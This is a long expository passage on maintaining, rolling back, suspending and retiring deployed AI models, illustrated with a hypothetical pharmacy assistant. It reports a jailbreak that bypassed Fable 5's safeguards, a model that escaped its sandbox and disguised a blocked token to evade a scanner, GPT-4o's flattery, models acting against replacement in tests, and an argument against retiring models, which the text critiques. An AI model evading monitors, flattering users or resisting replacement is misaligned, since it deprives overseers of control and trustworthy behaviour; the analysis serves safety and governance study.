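An update can make a model less resistant to attack as well as less accurate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes these losses of resistance as "robustness negative flips". The pharmacy should therefore include attempted attacks, such as hidden instructions in a prescription scan, in its paired comparison.

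### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of real requests, but customers see only the old version's replies. The chain can then compare both versions on the questions people ask. A fault like the original one, which affected 30 of 50,000 daily replies, would appear about 30 times in a day without harming anyone.

The engineers have to disable the new version's tools or connect them to a simulated order system. Otherwise both versions might change the same customer's order. A shadow run also roughly doubles the computing cost and creates another set of sensitive records for the chain to protect.

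A shadow run tests first replies well but is a poor test of longer conversations, because the customer sees only the old version's replies. If the new version's reply is a question about which strength is on the bottle, she can't answer it, and her next message responds to the old version instead. A shadow run also can't show whether customers understand the new replies.

### Releasing to a small share of customers

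In a staged release, the chain gives the new version to perhaps 1 percent of its customers. It should assign versions by customer rather than by request, so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation. Comparing these customers with the rest over the same days helps to separate the effect of the update from that of the start of hay fever season.

The dose-checking program normally flags about 100 of 50,000 daily replies, so a new version with 1 percent of the traffic would produce about seven flags a week at the same rate. Suppose the chain stops the release if there are 14 flags in a week. If the rate hasn't changed, this will happen in about 1.3 percent of weeks. If the rate has doubled, the chain will have only about a 54 percent chance of stopping the release within a week.

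One day at 10 percent of traffic would produce 5,000 replies, and a week at 1 percent would produce 3,500. The amount of evidence depends on the number of replies, so using a smaller share of traffic doesn't provide the same evidence with fewer customers exposed, but it gives staff more time to notice a problem and stop the release. If the syrup fault returned and the filter missed it, a week at 1 percent would produce about two wrong doses, compared with about 210 in a week of full service.

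Averages can hide problems at this stage too. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 post by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol the team had concentrated on average and median usage and missed cases in which some people's usage was substantially higher. The pharmacy should therefore continue its separate counts by language and its sampling of unflagged replies during the release.

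### Stopping rules

Before the release starts, the chain should write down the conditions that will stop it. Once it is under way, people who want it to succeed can usually find a reason to wait another day. Frequent checking also makes false results more likely. If two versions are equally good and the engineers test the accumulated data every day, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten days is about 19 percent. If they expand the release as soon as the new version looks significantly better, they'll sometimes do so because of luck.

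For the syrup repair, the rules might be:

- Return every customer to the old version if a pharmacist confirms a single wrong dose from the new one.
- Do the same if the 14th flag arrives at any time in the first week.
- Expand to 10 percent of customers only after seven full days, however good the early results are.
- Let the engineer on duty stop the release without asking a manager.

Checking every hour doesn't make the second rule less reliable, because the weekly count can only rise and so reaches 14 if and only if the final total is 14 or more. The rules deliberately make it easier to roll back than to expand. An unnecessary rollback loses the chain some time, but expanding a faulty version could hurt a child.

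### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery had gone through several of these steps. According to OpenAI, staff had tested many small training changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but combining them may have caused the flattery.

The evidence before launch was mixed:

- **Offline tests:** The results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a launch specifically measured flattery, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems.
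- **Trial with users:** A small number of people received the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users. They seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers:** Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well but left a few people with unfavorable impressions. It released the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

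A bigger trial might not have helped, because OpenAI's trials used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the update's training had also rewarded. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and trials. Before the launch, only the expert testers' impressions suggested that something was wrong. Customers' ratings could mislead the pharmacy too, because people may prefer an assistant that confidently states a dose to one that sends them to a pharmacist.

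OpenAI completed the rollout quickly, starting on Thursday, April 24, and finishing on Friday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. After two days of monitoring, the company had concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and it began the rollback on Monday. A slower release would probably have exposed fewer people to the model's flattery, but only if someone had been checking for it during the early stages.

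OpenAI then said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was an imperfect measure or a tester's judgement. Previously, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers.

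Letting human judgement block a launch seems the most important change, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Volunteers may help less, since people who sign up to test a chatbot probably differ from those who ask it for personal advice. OpenAI's account gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how strong the testers' warnings were compared with the other results.

### Going back to the old version

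A rollback returns service to an earlier version. It's often the fastest response to a bad update, but it also brings back that version's faults. If the pharmacy chain rolls back its syrup repair, the old weights will again produce the wrong volumes. The chain should therefore keep its filter after the new version launches, at least until it no longer expects to need the old one.

The same problem arises with deleted data. If the provider removed a customer's conversations from the new version, a rollback would restore a model trained on them. The provider could prepare another version of the old model without her data, but this would be a new model and need its own tests.

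To go back to the old version, the chain needs the old weights and the instructions, search documents, tools and filters that worked with them. If the new version has been saving notes about customers in a new format, the old one may not be able to read them. The loading software could also block the old version, because the list of approved versions is supposed to exclude models with known faults. To avoid this, the registry could mark the old version as approved for emergencies only, with the filter switched on.

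The provider also needs enough spare computing capacity to move all the traffic back. OpenAI's full rollback took around 24 hours, which the company attributed to keeping the service stable. The pharmacy should rehearse and time its own rollback, because 30 wrong doses a day is too many to tolerate while engineers work out how to restore the old version.

Customers of a hosted model may be unable to return to the old version, because every request to it fails once the provider shuts it down (Kim, 2026, *When the Model Retires*). A customer who switches on the old version's last day therefore cannot switch back. Kim studied 5,139 code changes on GitHub that appeared to move applications away from models or services due for shutdown. Only 4.5 percent of their descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression test suite, though 11 percent of the changes added at least one line of testing code.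 Many developers may keep their tests elsewhere, and some of the changes were not real migrations, but the figures suggest that developers seldom compare the old and new versions carefully.

### When a change needs fresh approval

Some owners also need a regulator's permission to release a patch. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer generally has to submit a new application if a software change could significantly alter the device's safety and effectiveness. An owner who retrains a model every few months could therefore have to submit many applications.

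A predetermined change control plan lets a device manufacturer get permission for changes in advance. According to Ropes & Gray (2024), the FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's original application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan and documents the work, according to Mondaq. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024.

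Vecchione summarises the three parts in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The table shows a hypothetical plan for the pharmacy's small classifier, as if the chain sold it in the United States as part of a medical device.

| Part of the plan | What the chain might write |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Every three months, retrain the classifier on new questions that pharmacists have labelled. Its purpose and languages stay the same. |
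| How to develop, test and introduce them | Hold back 1,000 questions for testing. Release only if the classifier recognises at least 99 in 100 dosing questions and misses none of the critical ones that it used to recognise. |
| Their likely effects | More customers will reach a pharmacist when they need one. The classifier may miss rare wordings, so staff will check a weekly sample. |

Such a plan suits routine retraining better than emergency repairs, because the manufacturer has to describe the change before it knows what will go wrong. The chain could have planned to retrain its classifier, but it probably wouldn't have foreseen a syrup with two strengths. Figures on how many manufacturers use these plans are hard to find, so it's unclear how often the plans replace new applications.

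The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which takes effect in stages in December 2027 and August 2028. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

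Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in service don't count as substantial if the provider decided on them in advance and described them in the original technical documentation. This exception resembles the FDA's plans and gives providers a good reason to think about maintenance before they launch. Under Article 25, another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

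Changes of purpose are fairly easy to recognise. If the chain first offered the assistant for questions about opening hours and later let it advise on children's doses, the assistant would clearly have a new purpose. It's harder to tell when a change "affects" compliance, since the Act doesn't specify how much worse a system must get. Abraham and Bucknall observe that existing rules focus mainly on the model's weights, although many changes are made to the instructions, filters and routing. The Act's definition refers to the whole AI system, so a new filter could count too.

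A paired comparison would help the chain decide. If the update breaks 30 cases but none of them violates a legal requirement, the chain has a reasonable argument that the system still complies. If several do, it shouldn't release the update. An unforeseen repair that needs a new assessment is harder to handle, because the chain can't use the new version yet and the old one still has the fault. Until the assessment is finished, the chain would have to rely on the filter or stop the assistant from answering questions about the syrup.

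## Suspending and retiring a model

If a fault is too dangerous to leave in service while engineers build and test a repair, the pharmacy chain can suspend its assistant, which means stopping or restricting the service but keeping the option to resume it. Retirement ends a model's service permanently. The chain doesn't control all of these decisions, because its provider can retire the rented model and a government can order the provider to withdraw it. Customers will still have questions about medicines when the assistant stops, so the chain has to prepare a fallback in advance.

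### Restrictions and their fallbacks

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the ways of limiting a deployed model into five groups, from blocking individual users to shutting the model down. The table applies these groups to the pharmacy.

| Restriction | What the chain might do | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block an account that keeps uploading scans with hidden instructions. | The customer can order by phone. |
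| Frequency | Limit each customer to ten messages an hour. | The app offers the leaflet search without the model. |
| Capabilities or features | Disconnect the order tool. | Customers change orders on the ordinary order page. |
| Uses | Stop answering questions about doses. | The app displays the leaflet and offers a pharmacist. |
| Shutdown | Switch the assistant off. | The leaflet search and pharmacists take over. |

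Owners can combine these measures. For instance, the chain could disconnect the order tool for customers but leave it available to staff. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and their business customers agree on fallbacks in advance and write them into contracts, especially where an interruption could hurt someone. The fallbacks they suggest are continued access for a list of approved users, an earlier version of the model, conventional software or human staff.

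Each of these options can fail. An earlier model may have the same fault, attackers may break into an approved user's account, and there may be too few staff. If the assistant sends 50,000 replies a day and a pharmacist needs three minutes for each, replacing it would take 2,500 hours of work a day, or more than 300 pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. If only 2,000 of the replies concern doses, 13 pharmacists could handle those while software displays leaflets and opening hours for everyone else. The chain should therefore decide in advance which questions have priority.

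NIST advises that when a system is causing severe harm, deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed", as quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). If a pharmacy suspends its chatbot, for example, interrupting a conversation about a child's fever with an error message probably would not be safe.

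Someone also needs the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for harms that develop too quickly for people to respond, and human judgement for cases nobody foresaw. They mention that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop it. They also warn that contracts that guarantee minimum uptime can push a company to restore a dangerous model too soon, so these contracts should make an exception for emergencies.

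O'Brien and colleagues base their framework on cybersecurity practice and invented scenarios, and they offer little data on how well it would work. The real shutdowns they cite were easy because few other products depended on the models yet. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. They feared that companies would hesitate longer to withdraw a model that many customers depended on.

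### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company received the export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had released the two models, both versions of one underlying model, on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

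Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and he lost access a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, but the service didn't switch him to it. A pharmacy that depended on Fable 5 would have lost its assistant on a Friday evening with no notice.

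The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found prompts that got past the safeguards and made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

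Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. The government then lifted the export controls on June 30, having approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after about 18 days, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

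The repair left the model's weights unchanged, so its underlying abilities presumably stayed the same. The 99 percent figure applies to one technique and is weak evidence about the next one. The new filter also flags more harmless programming requests, so a customer who measured wrong refusals before June 12 would have to measure them again.

It is harder to judge whether the bypass justified a suspension. Anthropic objected that if the whole industry had to recall models over one narrow jailbreak, essentially all new releases would stop. It also says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and a government may reasonably worry that a small hole in the safeguards of a very capable model will lead to a larger one. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how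 easily people can turn them into attacks and how easily people can find them. An agreed scale would have been more useful before the order. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability.

The order also shows why an owner needs precise access controls. The government restricted one group of users, but Anthropic had to shut out every user because it couldn't tell who belonged to that group. Mythos 5 could return earlier to organisations the government had approved by name.

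### OpenAI's internal pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a suspension that never affected outside customers. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then submitted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them as the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it.

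OpenAI's tests before this internal release hadn't covered such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable alone. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. Rating that as low severity seems lenient, and OpenAI publishes no detection rate that outsiders could use to judge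 for themselves. The replays also didn't reproduce the original conditions exactly.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the monitor may have missed some circumvention. The pharmacy chain should likewise treat a return from suspension as a new release and add a test for the fault that caused the suspension.

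### Orders to withdraw or delete a model

The EU's AI Act gives authorities more specific powers than the export controls used against Fable 5. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the Act must require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also ends use of the system by existing customers. If the operator does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The pharmacy could therefore lose its assistant because of a fault in the rented model, even if the chain had followed every rule that applied to it.

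The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies delete models as well as data. Its 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum required the deletion of face recognition models trained on users' pictures. A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, required the deletion of models built on children's data collected without proper parental consent. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case about face recognition that had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. It agreed to delete the images and the models built from them, and to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

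Deleting the whole model avoids the difficult question of whether it has forgotten particular records. But the company has to know which other models came from it, including fine-tuned copies, compressed versions and backups. If an order covers everything "derived" from the data, lawyers could also argue about whether that includes a new model trained on the old one's outputs. A registry that records each model's parent would settle most of these questions quickly. Without one, a company could report in good faith that it had complied while a copy was still in service.

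### Notice and migration

Most models leave service for ordinary reasons. Deprecation is the announcement that a provider will retire a model, and customers then have until the shutdown date to migrate to a replacement. Kim gives the notice periods that providers promised as of September 2026:

| Provider | Generally available models | Previews |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months, or three for specialised variants | As little as two weeks |
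| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | No separate period given |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date, which can move | At least two weeks |

Customers need these notices fairly often. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) examined 22 retirements at three providers and found a median of 16.4 months between release and retirement. If the chain needs three weeks to fine-tune and test a replacement, one week for a shadow run and two for a staged release, a 60-day notice leaves it about two and a half weeks to fix any problems.

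Most of the projects Kim studied didn't migrate before the model they used was shut down. Kim matched 5,139 code changes to official announcements and compared the date of the change with the shutdown date for the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged only 62 percent to be genuine migrations. False matches were more common before the shutdown dates, so correcting for them raised the share of late migrations from 72 to 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 79 to 84. In the uncorrected data, the median migration came 39 days after shutdown.

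A late migration doesn't always mean a broken service. The checkers classed 40 percent of the late migrations as repairs to something in use, 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent as tidying up lists of models. So roughly a third of all migrations (40 percent of the 82 percent that were late) were clearly repairs after the shutdown. The real share could be higher, because developers don't always describe what went wrong. Kim's method also misses applications that never migrated and those whose developers didn't name the old model when they changed the code.

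Longer notice went with earlier migration, though not consistently:

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

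In Kim's statistical model, the odds of a late migration are proportional to the length of notice raised to the power −1.36. Doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2^−1.36, or about 0.39. If 90 percent of migrations are late with 60 days' notice (odds of 9 to 1), about 78 percent would be late with 120 days' notice (odds of about 3.5 to 1).

This is only a correlation. Every notice shorter than four months came from Anthropic and every longer one from OpenAI, so other differences between their customers might explain some of the pattern. The best result comes from the Assistants API, a programming interface whose replacement required developers to rewrite code, which may have made them plan ahead. Two preview models retired with about six months' notice had late shares of 59 and 97 percent, so notice alone doesn't determine the outcome. A year's notice still seems likely to help the pharmacy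 more than 60 days would.

The checkers found silent failures in 8 percent of genuine migrations. One app that identified dog breeds always answered "Golden Retriever" after its model was gone. If the pharmacy's software responded to an error by repeating the last dose it had shown, customers could get hurt.

A provider could avoid the errors by automatically sending requests for the old model to its successor. The assistant would keep working, but with a model the chain had not tested. For dosing questions, it is safer for the assistant to fail visibly and then show the leaflet page than to answer with an untested model. Kim suggests including a retirement warning in the service's responses, because some developers learned of a shutdown only when their requests failed. Some of the warning emails may have gone to a contractor who had set up the account.

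### Fine-tuned copies, data and logs

When the provider retires the base model, the chain normally loses its fine-tuned copy, along with any syrup repair that the provider made in the weights or fitted to them, such as a learned prefix. Kim found that migrating a fine-tuned application meant adding a median of 693 lines of code, compared with six for applications that only sent prompts. The larger figure is approximate because it comes from only 62 cases, but the chain should expect to do more than change the model's name.

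Training the successor on the same customer conversations also weakens the privacy guarantee. If the provider fine-tunes each generation with ε = 1 for each customer, the total after five generations is 5. In the worst case, an attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that a customer's conversations were in the data could become 73 percent sure after one generation and 99.3 percent sure after five. At the median lifespan in Ku and Siddiqui's sample, five generations take less than seven years. The chain could use fresh conversations for each model or ask the provider to set a smaller ε for each round.

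Before the shutdown, the chain should save its assurance case, the tests for every known failure, the hashes of each component and a sample of old replies. It can then revoke the assistant's access keys, delete saved replies and search copies that contain customers' details, and ask the provider to confirm that it has deleted the training conversations and the fine-tuned copy. Engineers who delete data before saving these records may no longer be able to explain a past error.

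The law may require the chain to keep some of this for years. Ku and Siddiqui explain that Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep specified technical documents for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19 requires them to keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Deleting every log after 30 days would therefore be too soon if the assistant counted as high-risk. Neither article requires anyone to keep the model running.

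One service can also retire a model before another does. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on its own service on February 19, 2026, while Google Cloud set later dates. The chain should therefore mark a model as retired in its registry only after checking every service through which its app can reach the model, including the backup.

### Decisions and users left behind

Switching off the assistant doesn't correct the wrong doses it has already given. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title term for what a system leaves in an organisation after its withdrawal, including false records, work habits built around the system, lost skills, unresolved responsibility, damaged trust and continuing harm to the people affected. If the pharmacy's assistant had mistakenly recorded a customer as allergic to penicillin, staff would go on reading that note long after the model had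 gone. Pharmacists who had left questions about doses to the assistant for two years might also be slower to answer them.

Frimpong's best-documented example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning program from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The program treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case shows that most of the work of repairing harm can remain after a system is withdrawn. Officials' decisions caused much of this harm alongside the program's scores, so we can't tell from this case how much came from the model.

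Frimpong proposes that owners keep a record of the decisions a system influenced, give people a way to challenge them and name someone responsible for correcting them. Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure. Keeping the record is still sensible for the pharmacy, since it can't warn the parents who received a wrong syrup volume if it has deleted the only list of them.

Users may also miss a retired model. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from X that used the hashtag #keep4o. Some users defended the model for how it conversed and the relationship they felt they had with it. Others argued that the replacement was inadequate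 or that OpenAI had made the decision unfairly.

These posts can't show how many users felt this way, because people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. The counts also depend partly on how GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the posts. But the study identifies a problem that benchmark scores would miss, which is that a replacement can score better on every test and still disrupt how somebody works or talks with it.

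Before the retirement, in September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Wu also notes that OpenAI never provided a dated snapshot of GPT-4o's later version, so developers who preferred that version could not pin an exact copy. The most recent dated snapshot is from November 2024.

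OpenAI had reasons to move people from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It said the newer model reduced unhealthy emotional reliance, and it had already had to roll GPT-4o back once because of excessive flattery. Users' attachment to a model is therefore a reason to give them longer notice and help with the change, but a weak reason to keep a harmful version in service.

### Old evaluations and lost judges

Owners often use one language model to grade another, and the grader can retire too. Suppose the chain has used a hosted model to check whether the assistant's replies include all the leaflet's warnings. Let p be the share of replies that leave one out, s the share of those that the grader catches, and r the share of good replies it flags by mistake. Then

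share flagged = p · s + (1 − p) · r

If 2 percent of an assistant's replies are bad, a grader that catches 90 percent of bad replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones will flag 2.8 percent of all replies. A new grader that catches 95 percent of bad replies and wrongly flags 3 percent of good ones will flag 4.8 percent. Changing the grader therefore makes the assistant appear much worse, even though the assistant has not changed.

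The chain can correct for this if pharmacists have labelled a sample of replies, which allows it to estimate s and r for each grader:

p = (share flagged − r) / (s − r)

The new grader's result then gives (4.8 − 3)/(95 − 3), or about 2 percent, as it should. Engineers should run both graders on the same saved replies before the old one shuts down, which is possible only if they kept the replies as well as the scores.

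Ku and Siddiqui compared the decisions of four open models to approve or decline the same 50 cases. The hosting company Groq had recommended one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, as a replacement for another, Llama 3.3 70B. These two reached opposite decisions in 19 cases (38 percent), and approvals fell from 46 percent with Llama to 12 percent with GPT-OSS. When each model repeated a case three times, its decision varied in only about 2 percent of cases, so chance explains little of the difference between the two models.

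The sample is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 52 percent. The models also had different answer-length limits, which may account for part of the difference. Another recommended replacement reversed 64 percent of decisions, but the old model in that pair had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would have reversed many of its decisions.

Good records can still show what a retired model decided and what information it had, but not what it would have decided if one fact had been different. If a customer claims that the assistant would have offered her a pharmacist if she had written in English rather than Polish, the chain needs the old model to test the claim, because running the successor would only show how the successor responds.

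### Preserving weights

An owner can avoid some of these losses by keeping the weights after it ends the service. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is a small part of a model's cost. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Serving it requires expensive chips and staff to maintain the software. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* gives maintenance and limited capacity as the reasons it doesn't keep old models available.

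Under the promise, a retired model could later return to service, or an old evaluation could be rerun, if Anthropic allows it. Reproducing the model's old behaviour would also require its old instructions, filters and serving software. Preserving models can conflict with deleting customers' data. If the pharmacy chain's provider kept every fine-tuned copy, it would also keep whatever those copies had learned from customers who later withdrew their data. The provider could keep the base model and delete the chain's copy, unless a deletion order also covered the base model.

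Anthropic's motives include safety. In its alignment tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement by an updated version and had no other recourse. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, which they revised in April 2026, go much further and argue that retiring language models is wrong and that companies should avoid it. Their argument has roughly four steps:

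1. Language models have drives towards self-preservation.
2. Developers who try to control such models as adversaries create an unstable contest, which may get harder to win as models improve.
3. Cooperation between people and models may be a sturdier route to alignment, and repeated retirements undermine it.
4. Nobody knows whether models have moral status, so developers shouldn't take steps they may be unable to reverse.

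The last step is the most persuasive, but preserving the weights addresses much of it, because a stored model, unlike a deleted one, can be run again. Tessera and Janus could reply that retirement is still partly irreversible, because the users, researchers and conversations around a model disperse.

The claims about alignment are more doubtful. Misaligned actions in a constructed test show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in service or whether retiring fewer models would make such behaviour less common. Letting a model's resistance protect it from replacement could also be dangerous, because the owner most needs to withdraw a model when it behaves badly. And an old model that stays available keeps its known failures. A reasonable compromise is to preserve the weights, give researchers some access and reserve the right to end public service.

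### Released weights

These arrangements all assume that the owner controls the machines running the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model without the owner's permission. The owner can publish a corrected version, remove the old file from its website and ask hosting companies to do the same, but it can't change the copies on other people's computers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because its restrictions largely can't be enforced on them.

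A licence gives the owner a legal claim against people the owner can identify, which is little help against an anonymous user. A list of hashes can warn careful users about a faulty file, but it won't identify most modified copies, because their hashes differ.

Whether a patch helps after release depends on the fault. If a model gives wrong syrup volumes, people generally want the corrected version, and the harm falls as they install it. If the model explains how to make a weapon, the people who cause most concern will keep their old copy, even if 99 percent of users update. An owner should find such faults before release because it cannot contain them afterwards.

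Few counts exist of how many people run superseded weights, partly because private copies don't send usage data to the model's owner. Research papers offer some indirect evidence. Arif and colleagues built patches for LLaMA-2, a 2023 model, in 2025, and Patcher tested its backdoor repair on Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, in June 2026. These papers show that superseded versions remain easy to obtain and run. But researchers often choose old models so that they can compare results, so the papers provide little evidence of how many businesses still serve such models to customers.

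The same lack of control also protects users from unwanted retirements. When Groq directs its customers from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-OSS 120B, anyone with the Llama weights and enough computing power can keep using them. The pharmacy could choose a released model as the grader for its most important tests and save the weights, their hash, the serving software and the settings. It would then have to maintain that software itself, but no provider could retire the grader between comparisons.
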